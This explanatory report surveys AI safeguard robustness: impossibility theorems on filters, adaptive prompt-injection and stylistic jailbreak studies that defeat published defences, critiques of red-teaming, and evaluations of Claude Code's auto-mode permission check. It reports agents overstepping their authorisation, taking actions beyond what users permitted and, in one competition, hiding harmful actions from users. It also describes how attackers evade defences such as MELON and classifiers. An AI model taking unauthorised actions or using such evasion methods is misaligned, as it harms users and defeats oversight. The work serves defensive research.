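Researchers studied worst-case attacks on image classifiers before they studied jailbreaks. In the standard problem, an attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues) gives a typical rule: the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. This rule defines exactly which changes to a picture are allowed. Everyone can agree on whether an attack follows the rule and whether it worked, and researchers can sometimes prove that no allowed change will alter the label.

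No comparable rule exists for language. A jailbreak needn't resemble any original request, so there is no natural starting point for measuring distance. The number of words changed is also a poor measure, because a single change can reverse a sentence's meaning and two requests for the same thing can have no words in common. Researchers therefore let attackers send almost any input, but then have to decide which successes not to count. For example, if a user pastes in a dangerous text and the model repeats it, the model has produced dangerous text but the user has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues find no clear general standard for ruling out such trivial successes.

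Searching for the worst case is also harder with text than with images. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an algorithm can calculate which small change will do the most damage and repeat the step. Algorithms of this kind consistently beat humans at finding failures in image models. Text comes in separate words, which makes the calculation much less useful, and Rando and colleagues report that people working by hand still find worse failures than automated methods do. If the best available attacker is an inventive person, the strongest attack can't be automated, and two teams that test the same safeguard may reach different results because one has more skilled attackers.

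Even a successful attack is harder to recognise. Anyone can see that a picture is mislabelled, but a tester needs expertise to tell a working synthesis from plausible nonsense. Many studies leave this judgement to a second model, which an attack may fool along with the first. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer uses the testers' judge model as an output filter. The system is then guaranteed a perfect score, because it blocks everything that the judge would have counted as a failure.

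Rando and colleagues also record a counterargument, that enforcing an absolute prohibition may be conceptually simpler than classifying images. An image classifier has to be able to give every label in the right circumstances, whereas a model that must never explain how to make nerve agents can refuse in all circumstances. The argument holds for a narrow rule, but it helps less when the forbidden material overlaps with ordinary chemistry, because the developer must then draw a line somewhere and an attacker can test requests close to it. Even robustness to small changes in images, a simpler problem, remains largely unsolved after a decade of research.

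### Vassilev's theorem

If the possible attacks are unlimited, perhaps no fixed set of rules can stop them all. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, tried to prove this. His preprint *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. A journal version appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

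Vassilev starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy marks some of the possible prompts as unacceptable. Vassilev treats every guardrail, from refusal training to an output filter, as a *checker*: a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The argument, which follows a 1974 version of Gödel's theorem by Gregory Chaitin, has four steps:

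1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts. If there were a longest one, an attacker could put a harmless sentence in front of it and get a longer one.
2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many unacceptable prompts *x*, it is therefore true that every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits.
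3. Now write a program that searches through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement. The program consists of some fixed code and the number *n*, which takes up only about log₂ *n* bits. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
4. If the search ever printed an *x*, a program shorter than *n* bits would have printed it, and the statement that the checker accepted would be false. A correct checker accepts no false statements, so the search never ends. The checker therefore never confirms the statement for any *x*, although it is true for infinitely many.

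Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. But the statements the checker can't confirm are about the length of the programs that print a prompt, not about whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without any information about the shortest program that prints it. The search in step 3 also has to run through the unacceptable prompts, so the proof assumes a way of recognising them.

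Vassilev's proof doesn't contain the further argument needed to get from the unprovable statement to a successful jailbreak. Suppose a company forbids every prompt containing the word "sarin". There are infinitely many such prompts, and the proof's four steps apply to them without change, yet a few lines of code can block them all and let everything else through. The policy is a poor one, since people can ask about sarin without naming it, but no prompt it forbids can get through.

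Vassilev also proves a version for real systems, whose context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) are limited. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can print every unacceptable prompt, so the statement about program length is false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied in this case because the checker never accepts the statement, but failing to accept a false statement isn't a weakness in a checker.

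If a model's context window is limited, a perfect filter exists in principle once somebody has fixed which prompts are forbidden, because a finite list could give the right answer for each prompt, but nobody could write that list. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, the number of full-length prompts is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Vassilev also points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits.

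### The theorem on finite rulebooks

Pérez-Acle (2026) proves a narrower result in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. An AI agent writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook of permitted programs and another of forbidden ones, and every verdict needs a *certificate*, finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle considers three requirements: never perform a forbidden action, never let the published output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually. No pair of rulebooks can sort every program correctly for any of the three.

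A record of one run can prove that a program has performed a forbidden action, but no finite record of good behaviour can prove that it never will. Pérez-Acle makes this precise with a program that silently runs another computation and performs the forbidden action only if that computation finishes, so the program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A rulebook that could be used to certify every safe program could therefore also be used to confirm that any endless computation is endless, which Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, the program checks even numbers one after another and performs the action only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Certifying that program as safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture.

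The theorem assumes that the agent can write any program, that the program can run for any length of time, and that the rule concerns what the program visibly does. With a time limit, a gatekeeper can always get the right answer by running the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle shows that no gatekeeper that is always right can do much better than this in the worst case.

Vassilev concludes that something harmful will always get in, whereas under Pérez-Acle's theorem, a gatekeeper can keep out every unsafe program but will have to turn away some safe ones. Operating systems already use such a gatekeeper, the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to the system's core only if it can prove that the extension is safe. If the verifier has no bugs, no attacker can get an unsafe extension past it, but developers have to rewrite some harmless extensions.

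Other proofs from November 2026 show the same trade-off. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial definition of danger based on what programs do, no guardrail between an agent and a computer can block every dangerous program and nothing else. It also proves that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many. This second result is perhaps the closest thing to a sound version of the claim about finite sets of rules, but it applies only to rules that name programs one by one, since the single rule "block every program" would block all the dangerous ones.

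Amer and colleagues consider a model that can produce any text and a filter on its outputs. A filter can block exactly the texts a policy forbids if and only if the policy is *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm can always tell whether a text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that will ever do something harmful is not. For an undecidable policy, any filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones, though these can still be a negligible share of real use. They also show that, for any policy and any pattern of use fixed in advance, some filter blocks everything forbidden while blocking permitted outputs as rarely as one likes. It passes the permitted texts on a long finite list and blocks everything else. However, no single algorithm can construct such filters for an undecidable policy.

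For agents, monitoring can also avoid this problem. Nobody can always predict from a program's text whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that watches the program run can stop it just before it does. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be perfect if the harmful actions have been listed and the monitor can observe and stop every action. Claude Code's fixed rules against particular actions are close to this kind of monitoring. The approach doesn't suit a rule such as "write nothing that would help a poisoner", because the harm comes after the text has left the system.

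### What the theorems leave open

The existence of a defeating input determines *w*, but an auditor needs to know *r*. Vassilev concedes that the proof gives attackers no method, and Amer and colleagues point out that theirs doesn't determine how likely a successful attack is or what resources it would take. Such a theorem can hold both for a filter that an untrained person can defeat in a minute and for one that every computer in the world would need a century to defeat.

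Pérez-Acle does give a method, though it requires the gatekeeper's code. The attacker writes a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. Pérez-Acle tested seven gatekeepers that answered without running a program to its time limit, and each misjudged the program written against it at all eight time limits tested. Random programs were far easier to judge. In a sample of 2.2 million, of which 1.6% were unsafe, running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one whose status Pérez-Acle could establish. This difference between programs written against a gatekeeper and random ones is the gap between *r* and *q*.

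The recipe probably wouldn't work on a large learned classifier. The hostile program has to contain a copy of the gatekeeper, which took a few hundred characters in Pérez-Acle's simulations. A classifier with a billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is two gigabytes, while a prompt of a million tokens holds about four megabytes of English text. The program wouldn't fit unless it could call an external copy of the classifier. A shorter program may well fool the classifier, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

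*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but take a known amount of computation to solve. It constructs a language model that can solve a puzzle hidden in a prompt and follow the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish the hostile prompt from an innocent one. The attacker needs hardly more computation than an innocent user, but detecting the attack takes a lot, on the usual assumptions of cryptography. Ball and colleagues prove only that such models exist, and they admit that the one they construct may behave in a contrived way. The result is a warning about filters that are much weaker than the model they guard, which developers have a commercial reason to build.

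Most chatbot safeguards are learned, and they only partly meet the theorems' assumptions. A trained classifier produces a score without written rules or a proof. Vassilev argues that the theorem still applies because the classifier computes, but a limit on what a system can prove isn't automatically a limit on what it can classify correctly. Amer and colleagues' theorem does cover learned filters, since it applies to anything a computer can run, but it requires a precisely defined policy. "Give no help with chemical weapons" isn't precise enough until somebody specifies what counts as help. Their result on harmful instructions assumes a recipient who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they say it isn't a theorem about persuasion.

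Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, come closer to one sort of learned safeguard: a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. They prove that a wrapper can't have all three of these properties:

- It is continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

The proof treats prompts as points in a connected space, with a danger score that varies continuously. Because the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged, it must also leave unchanged some prompts that score exactly at the safety threshold. Showing that clearly unsafe prompts also pass through unchanged requires further assumptions. Bhatt and colleagues list refusal training, output filters, human review and classifiers that simply block a prompt as outside the theorem's scope. Most of the safeguards that OpenAI describes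 for Astra are of these kinds.

None of these theorems shows that a particular company's filter will fail against a particular attacker. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%.

### Making attacks unaffordable

In a June 2026 news release, NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that defenders should aim for a state in which finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford. The plan combines red teams that search continuously for new attacks, regular updates against the attacks they find, and preparations to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. In the terms used here, the aim is to keep *r*(𝒜, *b*) low for every budget that a real attacker could have, and to accept that it may be high for larger budgets.

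This is sensible advice, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. Defenders without a perfect filter would want to make attacks harder even if such a filter were possible. The theorem also doesn't show that the plan will work. Vassilev reasons that updating the rules makes the attacker's task harder because prompts that defeated the old rules may fail against the new ones. How much harder depends on how many other prompts still defeat the rules and how easily an attacker can find one by modifying a blocked prompt. If there are millions of similar prompts that still work, a patch that blocks one may add only minutes to the search.

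Attackers can also share their work. One group may spend a year finding a universal jailbreak, and everyone who reads about it can then use it without repeating the search. Vassilev warns that hackers who find a weakness in one company's system are usually quick to exploit the same weakness in another's. The relevant effort is therefore the combined effort of everyone who is looking, including hobbyists who publish what they find. A defender can make a shared attack less useful by blocking it quickly, so robustness also depends on how fast the defender updates the system. Quick blocking helps against a fraudster who needs the jailbreak every day, but much less against a poisoner who needs it once.

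Encryption, like an AI safeguard, can work by making an attack take too much effort. Anyone could in principle read an encrypted message by trying every key, but the search would take too long. A cipher's designer can calculate how long, because each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try. Developers of AI safeguards can retrain a classifier or add a layer, but they have no formula for how much effort that adds for an attacker. They estimate how much effort an attack takes from the easiest one found so far, and someone may soon find an easier one.

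## What happens to defences when attackers adapt

Researchers who publish a defence usually test it themselves and report that attacks on it rarely succeed. Other researchers have often later broken the same defence with an attack designed for it. Comparing the two results shows how well a static test predicts robustness.

This happened to image classifiers first. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated pictures. In 2018 they and Anish Athalye showed that several newer defences gave a false sense of security, because changes that could fool the classifier still existed and were only harder to calculate. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and others published adaptive attacks on more recent defences. According to Nasr and colleagues, who include Carlini and Tramèr, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences from the field's top conferences.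 They think researchers now test language-model defences less well than they tested image defences a decade ago. Many defenders reuse a fixed list of old attacks, or run a generic attack without adjusting it to the defence.

### Twelve defences under attack

For their October 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues chose 12 defences of four kinds:

- *Prompting*: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add markers or instructions to the prompt.
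- *Training*: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- *Filtering*: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to detect attacks.
- *Secret knowledge*: Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The attacks came from four families, all of which repeatedly propose inputs, score the results, keep the best and revise them. Gradient attacks calculate which words to change. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model on its own successes, and in this study that model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, here for up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth family consisted of more than 500 people who competed online for $20,000 in prizes and weren't told whether a defence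 was running.

For each defence, the team used the attacks they expected to work best. Most of the attack success rates were above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Circuit Breakers and StruQ failed every time, and RPO failed 98% of the time.

The search attack ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing prompt injection. This table gives the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded against two models. "Static" means a fixed attack that comes with AgentDojo. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed when nobody attacked it.

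| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
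| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini results show the problem with static tests most clearly. The fixed attack never worked on this model, even without a defence, so a developer could have added any of the seven defences and reported an attack success rate of zero. Under the search attack, the rates ranged from 47% to 81%. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it.

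People did better than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one competitor succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because it counts hundreds of them as a single attacker. Three individuals tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Meta-SecAlign and MELON

Meta-SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. Its developers reported that static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues measured a 5% success rate with the static attack and 96% with their search. The training had some effect, since the median successful search needed 37 queries, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model, but the extra queries usually wouldn't stop an attacker.

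MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise whatever the agent has read. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON treats the material as containing a planted instruction. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON stopped every static attack.

With Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios even though the attacking model had no information about MELON. By chance, some of the planted texts caused the harmful action only in the first run, so the two runs didn't match and MELON did not flag them. When the attacking model also had MELON's paper and code, it learned to produce such texts deliberately, and the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret would therefore have protected about one scenario in five.

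### A smaller gap in a later study

In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven defences and two small open models in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. For each defence, they recorded the success rates of the most effective static and adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average across the seven defences was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the static one.

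The defences in this average differed widely. On Qwen3-4B, PIGuard did much better than Prompt Sandwiching in the static test (5.7% against 25.5%) but much worse under adaptive attack (50% against 27.5%).

However, the two sets of rates come from different cases. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so He and colleagues ran them on 40 cases instead of the 420 they used for static attacks, and chose cases where the undefended model was already vulnerable. This probably exaggerates the gap. The highest rate against the undefended model also rose, from 46.2% to 57.5%, and the published figures don't separate the effect of the harder cases from that of the better attacks.

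Adaptive attacks also succeeded much less often than in the 2025 study. Meta-SecAlign's training method failed in 25% of cases on Qwen3-4B, compared with 96% on the 70B model. The models and cases differ, and the search had 200 queries per case instead of 800.

Defences for agents that look at web pages show a similar pattern. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adapting the attack raised its success rate against a defence called SnapGuard from 15.9% to 80.6% on one type of agent. Against another defence, DeAction, the rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%. The largest increases were against the defences that had looked strongest under the fixed attack.

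### Why training on known attacks did not carry over

A defence trained on examples learns whatever separates those examples from ordinary text. If the planted instructions in the training data are all blunt commands, the model can learn to treat bluntness as the sign of an attack. An attacker can then ask for the same action in the tone of a routine office note. He et al. argue that all the defences they tested share this weakness, because each decides whether a text looks or behaves like an attack, and the attacker writes the text. None checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker can't change.

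Adding thousands of generated attacks to a model's training data is little better than adding a few if they all use the same trick. He et al. generated attacks with a model that was rewarded for each success. It found a trick that worked and kept repeating it, so most of the new examples followed two templates. Training on them made the defended model more resistant to attacks of those kinds, but the success rate of an unfamiliar kind rose slightly, from 25.7% to 30.7%.

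Nasr and colleagues note that in earlier work on images, training made classifiers meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against the current version of the model throughout the training. Even then, the classifiers were robust only to the kinds of attack that the training covered.

### Harmful requests in literary and scholarly style

Refusal training may have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from AILuminate, a public safety test from the industry body MLCommons. They had a language model rewrite each request in one of five styles, including a cyberpunk story, a theological debate and dense administrative prose, while keeping the harmful goal. They sent the original and rewritten requests to 31 models from 11 providers. A panel of three other models judged the replies, and people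 settled the uncertain cases.

The original requests got a harmful reply 3.84% of the time, and the rewritten ones about 55% of the time. The most effective style reached nearly 65% and the least effective 37%. The increase varied widely by provider. It was 14 percentage points for Anthropic's models, which gave harmful replies to 16.7% of the rewritten requests, and 72.5 points for Moonshot AI's models.

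This was a static test, since nobody revised a request after seeing a reply. It shows that changing the style of a request can be enough to defeat a safeguard, without searching for a wording that works. It may understate what attackers could do if they adapted, because they could drop the styles that failed and improve the ones that worked.

The judges counted a reply as harmful if it engaged with the request and gave advice, without checking whether the advice would work. The requests also cover 15 kinds of harm, including defamation and bad advice about elections, so the 55% is not a rate of successful weapons instruction. The comparison with 3.84% is still fair because the same panel judged both sets by the same rules.

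### Academic defences and generous budgets

Most of the 12 defences came from academic papers, and a company's product may combine several layers that no paper describes, so the results may not fully apply to commercial products. However, one of the 12, Model Armor, is a commercial Google service, and it failed in 90% of scenarios when protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading released models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hid it from the user. Every model failed, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

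These rates can't be compared directly with the 90% figure, because they measure the share of attempts that succeed, whereas the search results measure the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 800 would succeed 98% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because successes cluster in the easier scenarios.

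A second objection is that the attackers had unrealistic resources. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave them plenty of computing power, but the successful searches used little of it. In their AgentDojo tests, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across combinations of model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the search attack with cheaper models and put the cost of attacking all 80 scenarios at under $200, even if every search runs to the end and fails.

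The attackers had generous access to their targets. When the search attacked a filter, it could see the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker usually can't. The human competitors succeeded with less information, but they too could watch the agent work and try again. An attacker who can't practise on the target has a much harder task. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that attacks developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. Their best method succeeded about 45% of the time against the small model Qwen3-4B and about 5% of the time against GPT-5, even when it could query GPT-5 directly.

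The third objection, that the rates aren't comparable across defences, is correct, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. They tested each defence largely as its own developers had. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model printed a particular phrase, while an attack on RPO succeeded if the model produced harmful content. The human results are even harder to compare, because different people attempted different challenges. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, which more likely reflects who took part than any harm done by the defence. The results therefore can't be used to decide which of the 12 defences is best. The main finding doesn't depend on a ranking, because it compares each defence's results under weak attacks with its results under strong ones.

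A low attack success rate on a static test is therefore not evidence of robustness, although a high one is evidence of weakness. Some safeguards in use may still be strong, because Nasr and colleagues left out one promising group, agents that plan all their actions before they read any untrusted material. A planted instruction can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. However, such agents can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what they read.

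### Defences that held up better

In autumn 2026 Chen and colleagues published a successor to Meta-SecAlign that did much better under adaptive attack. They identified two faults in the original. It was trained on weak, fixed attacks, and its training objective kept its behaviour on poisoned documents close to the undefended model's, when that behaviour needed to change.

Their method, SecPO, uses a different reference. Let *x*_clean be a document without a planted instruction and *x*_inj the same document with one, and let π(· | *x*) be the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible replies. The ideal model would satisfy

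π_ideal(· | *x*_inj) = π_undefended(· | *x*_clean).

That is, it would respond to the poisoned document as the undefended model responds to the clean one. Nobody has such a model, but during training the developers have both versions of each document, so they can compute the undefended model's response to the clean one and train towards it. They also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, they made 240 attempts to find a good attack against the current version of a small Llama model, then reused those attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

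This table compares the two methods on Qwen3.6-27B. The first two rows come from a test of instruction-following and the last from the 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Both search attacks had up to 800 attempts per case.

| Attack | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| Search | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Search, AgentDojo | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The two models differ by about one percentage point on the static test and by 80 points under the search attack. The new model completed ordinary tasks about as well as the undefended one. Stronger training attacks explain only part of the improvement. With the old objective, they lowered the 93.7% to 60.9%, and the rest of the improvement came from the new objective. The Qwen model learned from attacks on a different model, so a fixed set of examples can carry over to another model if the attacks are strong and the objective is right.

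Chen and colleagues tested their own defence and expect that stronger attacks may defeat it. Their model also needs the surrounding software to label untrusted text, and they tested it mainly with its reasoning switched off. He and colleagues report a good result for their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check each action against the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 7.5% of the time, but that is three successes in 40 cases, and the attack budgets were smaller.

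Some defences stop attackers from achieving one goal but not another. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes a defence that adjusts the internal activations of an agent's model. Adaptive attackers got the agent to use the wrong tool in only 3 of 18 cases, but they succeeded in 13 of 18 when they tried to change the details of an action, such as the recipient of a payment. An audit that tested only the first goal would have rated the defence as robust.

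An attack may also fail because it is weak rather than because the defence is strong. *RAISED* (2026) used an automated attack that learns from its successes, but in most configurations the attack never succeeded and so had nothing to learn from. The paper claimed robustness only to static attacks, rather than reporting success rates near zero, and explained that a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

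The strength of the attacker matters even for the most robust recent models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack by 16 AI agents that worked in teams, shared notes and built on each other's best attempts. They tried to trick a target agent into a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording somebody's blood pressure while booking a tutor. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, turned off the defences outside the model, so the results apply only to the model itself.

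Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks in all 100 scenarios when the attackers were copies of one of three smaller Gemini models with 150 queries. When the attackers were copies of Argon itself, it resisted in 87 scenarios, and in 66 when they had the full budget of 320 queries. The success rates of earlier attacks by people had fallen below 1% on recent Gemini models. *GPT-Red* (2026), on OpenAI's automated attacker, likewise found that giving the attacker more computation clearly raised its success rate.

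Outsiders may not have an attacker as strong as Argon. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refuse to help construct such attacks, while several Chinese open models agree to help. When Kurakin and colleagues used three open models as attackers, Argon resisted in at least about 97% of scenarios. A company could reasonably rely on that result today, but it would have to repeat the test whenever a stronger open model came out.

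## How red-team results are read as proof of robustness

When a red team reports that it couldn't make a system fail, the result is often evidence of little more than the presence of a safeguard. It sounds like evidence of robustness because the team was trying to make the system fail. But a team that sends prepared prompts and never revises them has run a static test. A team that adapts but stops after a week has tested the safeguard only against attackers who give up after a week. If the report doesn't describe the testers' skill, readers can't tell whether the safeguard held because it was strong or because the testers were weak. A team hired to look for one kind of attack also leaves the others untried.

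How much a red-team result shows about robustness also depends on the rule for when testing stops. Suppose a team finds five jailbreaks, the developer blocks each one, and the engagement ends. The report can truthfully state that no known jailbreak still works, although nobody has looked for a sixth. That statement would be much stronger evidence of robustness if the team had agreed beforehand to continue until it had spent a further 200 hours without a success.

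### The charge of "security theater"

A 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a structured effort to find a system's flaws. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues objected that this definition left open which flaws to look for, who should look, what resources they should have, and whether red-teaming was enough by itself to judge a model safe. They argued that offering red-teaming as the answer to every regulatory worry "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

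The evidence came from six exercises that companies and others had described publicly. They included tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones. Developers hoped that a broad brief would produce varied attacks, but some testers with little time kept returning to whatever topic produced harmful replies most easily. Such an exercise could find hundreds of failures but none involving nerve agents, because nobody worked on that topic for long.

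Crowds of testers worked against a time limit and could only send the model messages. Subject experts usually had more time, and some had versions of the model without its safeguards. Only three of the six exercises published specific examples of the harmful behaviour that testers found, and one of those released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

Feffer and colleagues relied on public documents and accepted that companies might be using red-teaming effectively in private. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, still treats the practice as an important way to find safety and security risks. The two positions are compatible. Engineers can fix a flaw that a red team finds even if the team documented its methods badly. But when the team finds nothing, readers need that documentation to judge how hard the team looked.

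Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from a 2000 paper by Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that people who treat it as one may hear less about possible vulnerabilities. Staff who expect to be graded have a reason to keep quiet about the weak spots they know of.

### Small sets, short budgets and weak attacks

Some reports from 2026 give much more detail. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a figure for the computation used in part of its automated search. Readers can also use the added detail to work out how little some tests could have shown.

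*CodeIPI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's prompt-injection test for programming agents, has 35 samples with a planted attack and ten harmless ones. No model raised a false alarm on the harmless samples, but a model that would do so on a quarter of similar material still has about a 6% chance of raising none in ten. An agent that resisted all 35 attacks could still fail on up to 8% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. A set of this size is useful for comparing models quickly, but certifying one as robust would take more evidence.

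The number of attempts can change the result as much as the choice of attacks. *CoER* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection and tests it on 1,187 cases with four attacking models. With one attempt per case, attacks succeeded in 0.25% of cases (about three). With eight attempts, at least one attack succeeded in 4.97% of cases (about 59). Eight independent attempts with a 0.25% chance each would have succeeded in only about 2% of cases, so some of the attackers were probably better than others at particular cases. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only the first, without the number of attempts, would think the defence twenty times as strong.

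Some attacks, like the fixed one that Nasr and colleagues tried on GPT-5 Mini, never succeed even without a defence. In one part of *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), Claude Code completed 288 tasks without proposing an unauthorised action. The paper rightly calls the defence's efficacy "uncalibrated" in those runs.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode, the automatic check on the actions of Anthropic's programming agent, was tested repeatedly in 2026, and Anthropic published the first results in March. The full check missed nine of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. That is 17%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out. Anthropic advised against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure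 with auto mode.

An independent stress test by Ji, Li and colleagues, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), appeared in April. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs. The user's aim was clear in each, but many were vague about which jobs or files it covered. For every request, the researchers fixed in advance which targets the user had authorised.

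The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them reached beyond the authorised targets. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142, or 81%. In 51 of those cases, the agent had edited a file inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running its classifier. The other 91 of the 142 went to the classifier, which allowed 64, or 70%. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any permission check.

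Nobody was attacking the system in this test, so the result concerns the presence of safety constraints rather than their robustness. Ji and colleagues stress that it doesn't refute Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. Another model, Claude Opus, judged which actions were unsafe, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 sampled cases.

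In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the evidence behind the decision. In one study, 1,053 paid testers each saw a single clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

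In another, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks Apollo shared, and Apollo then retested it, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic had commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

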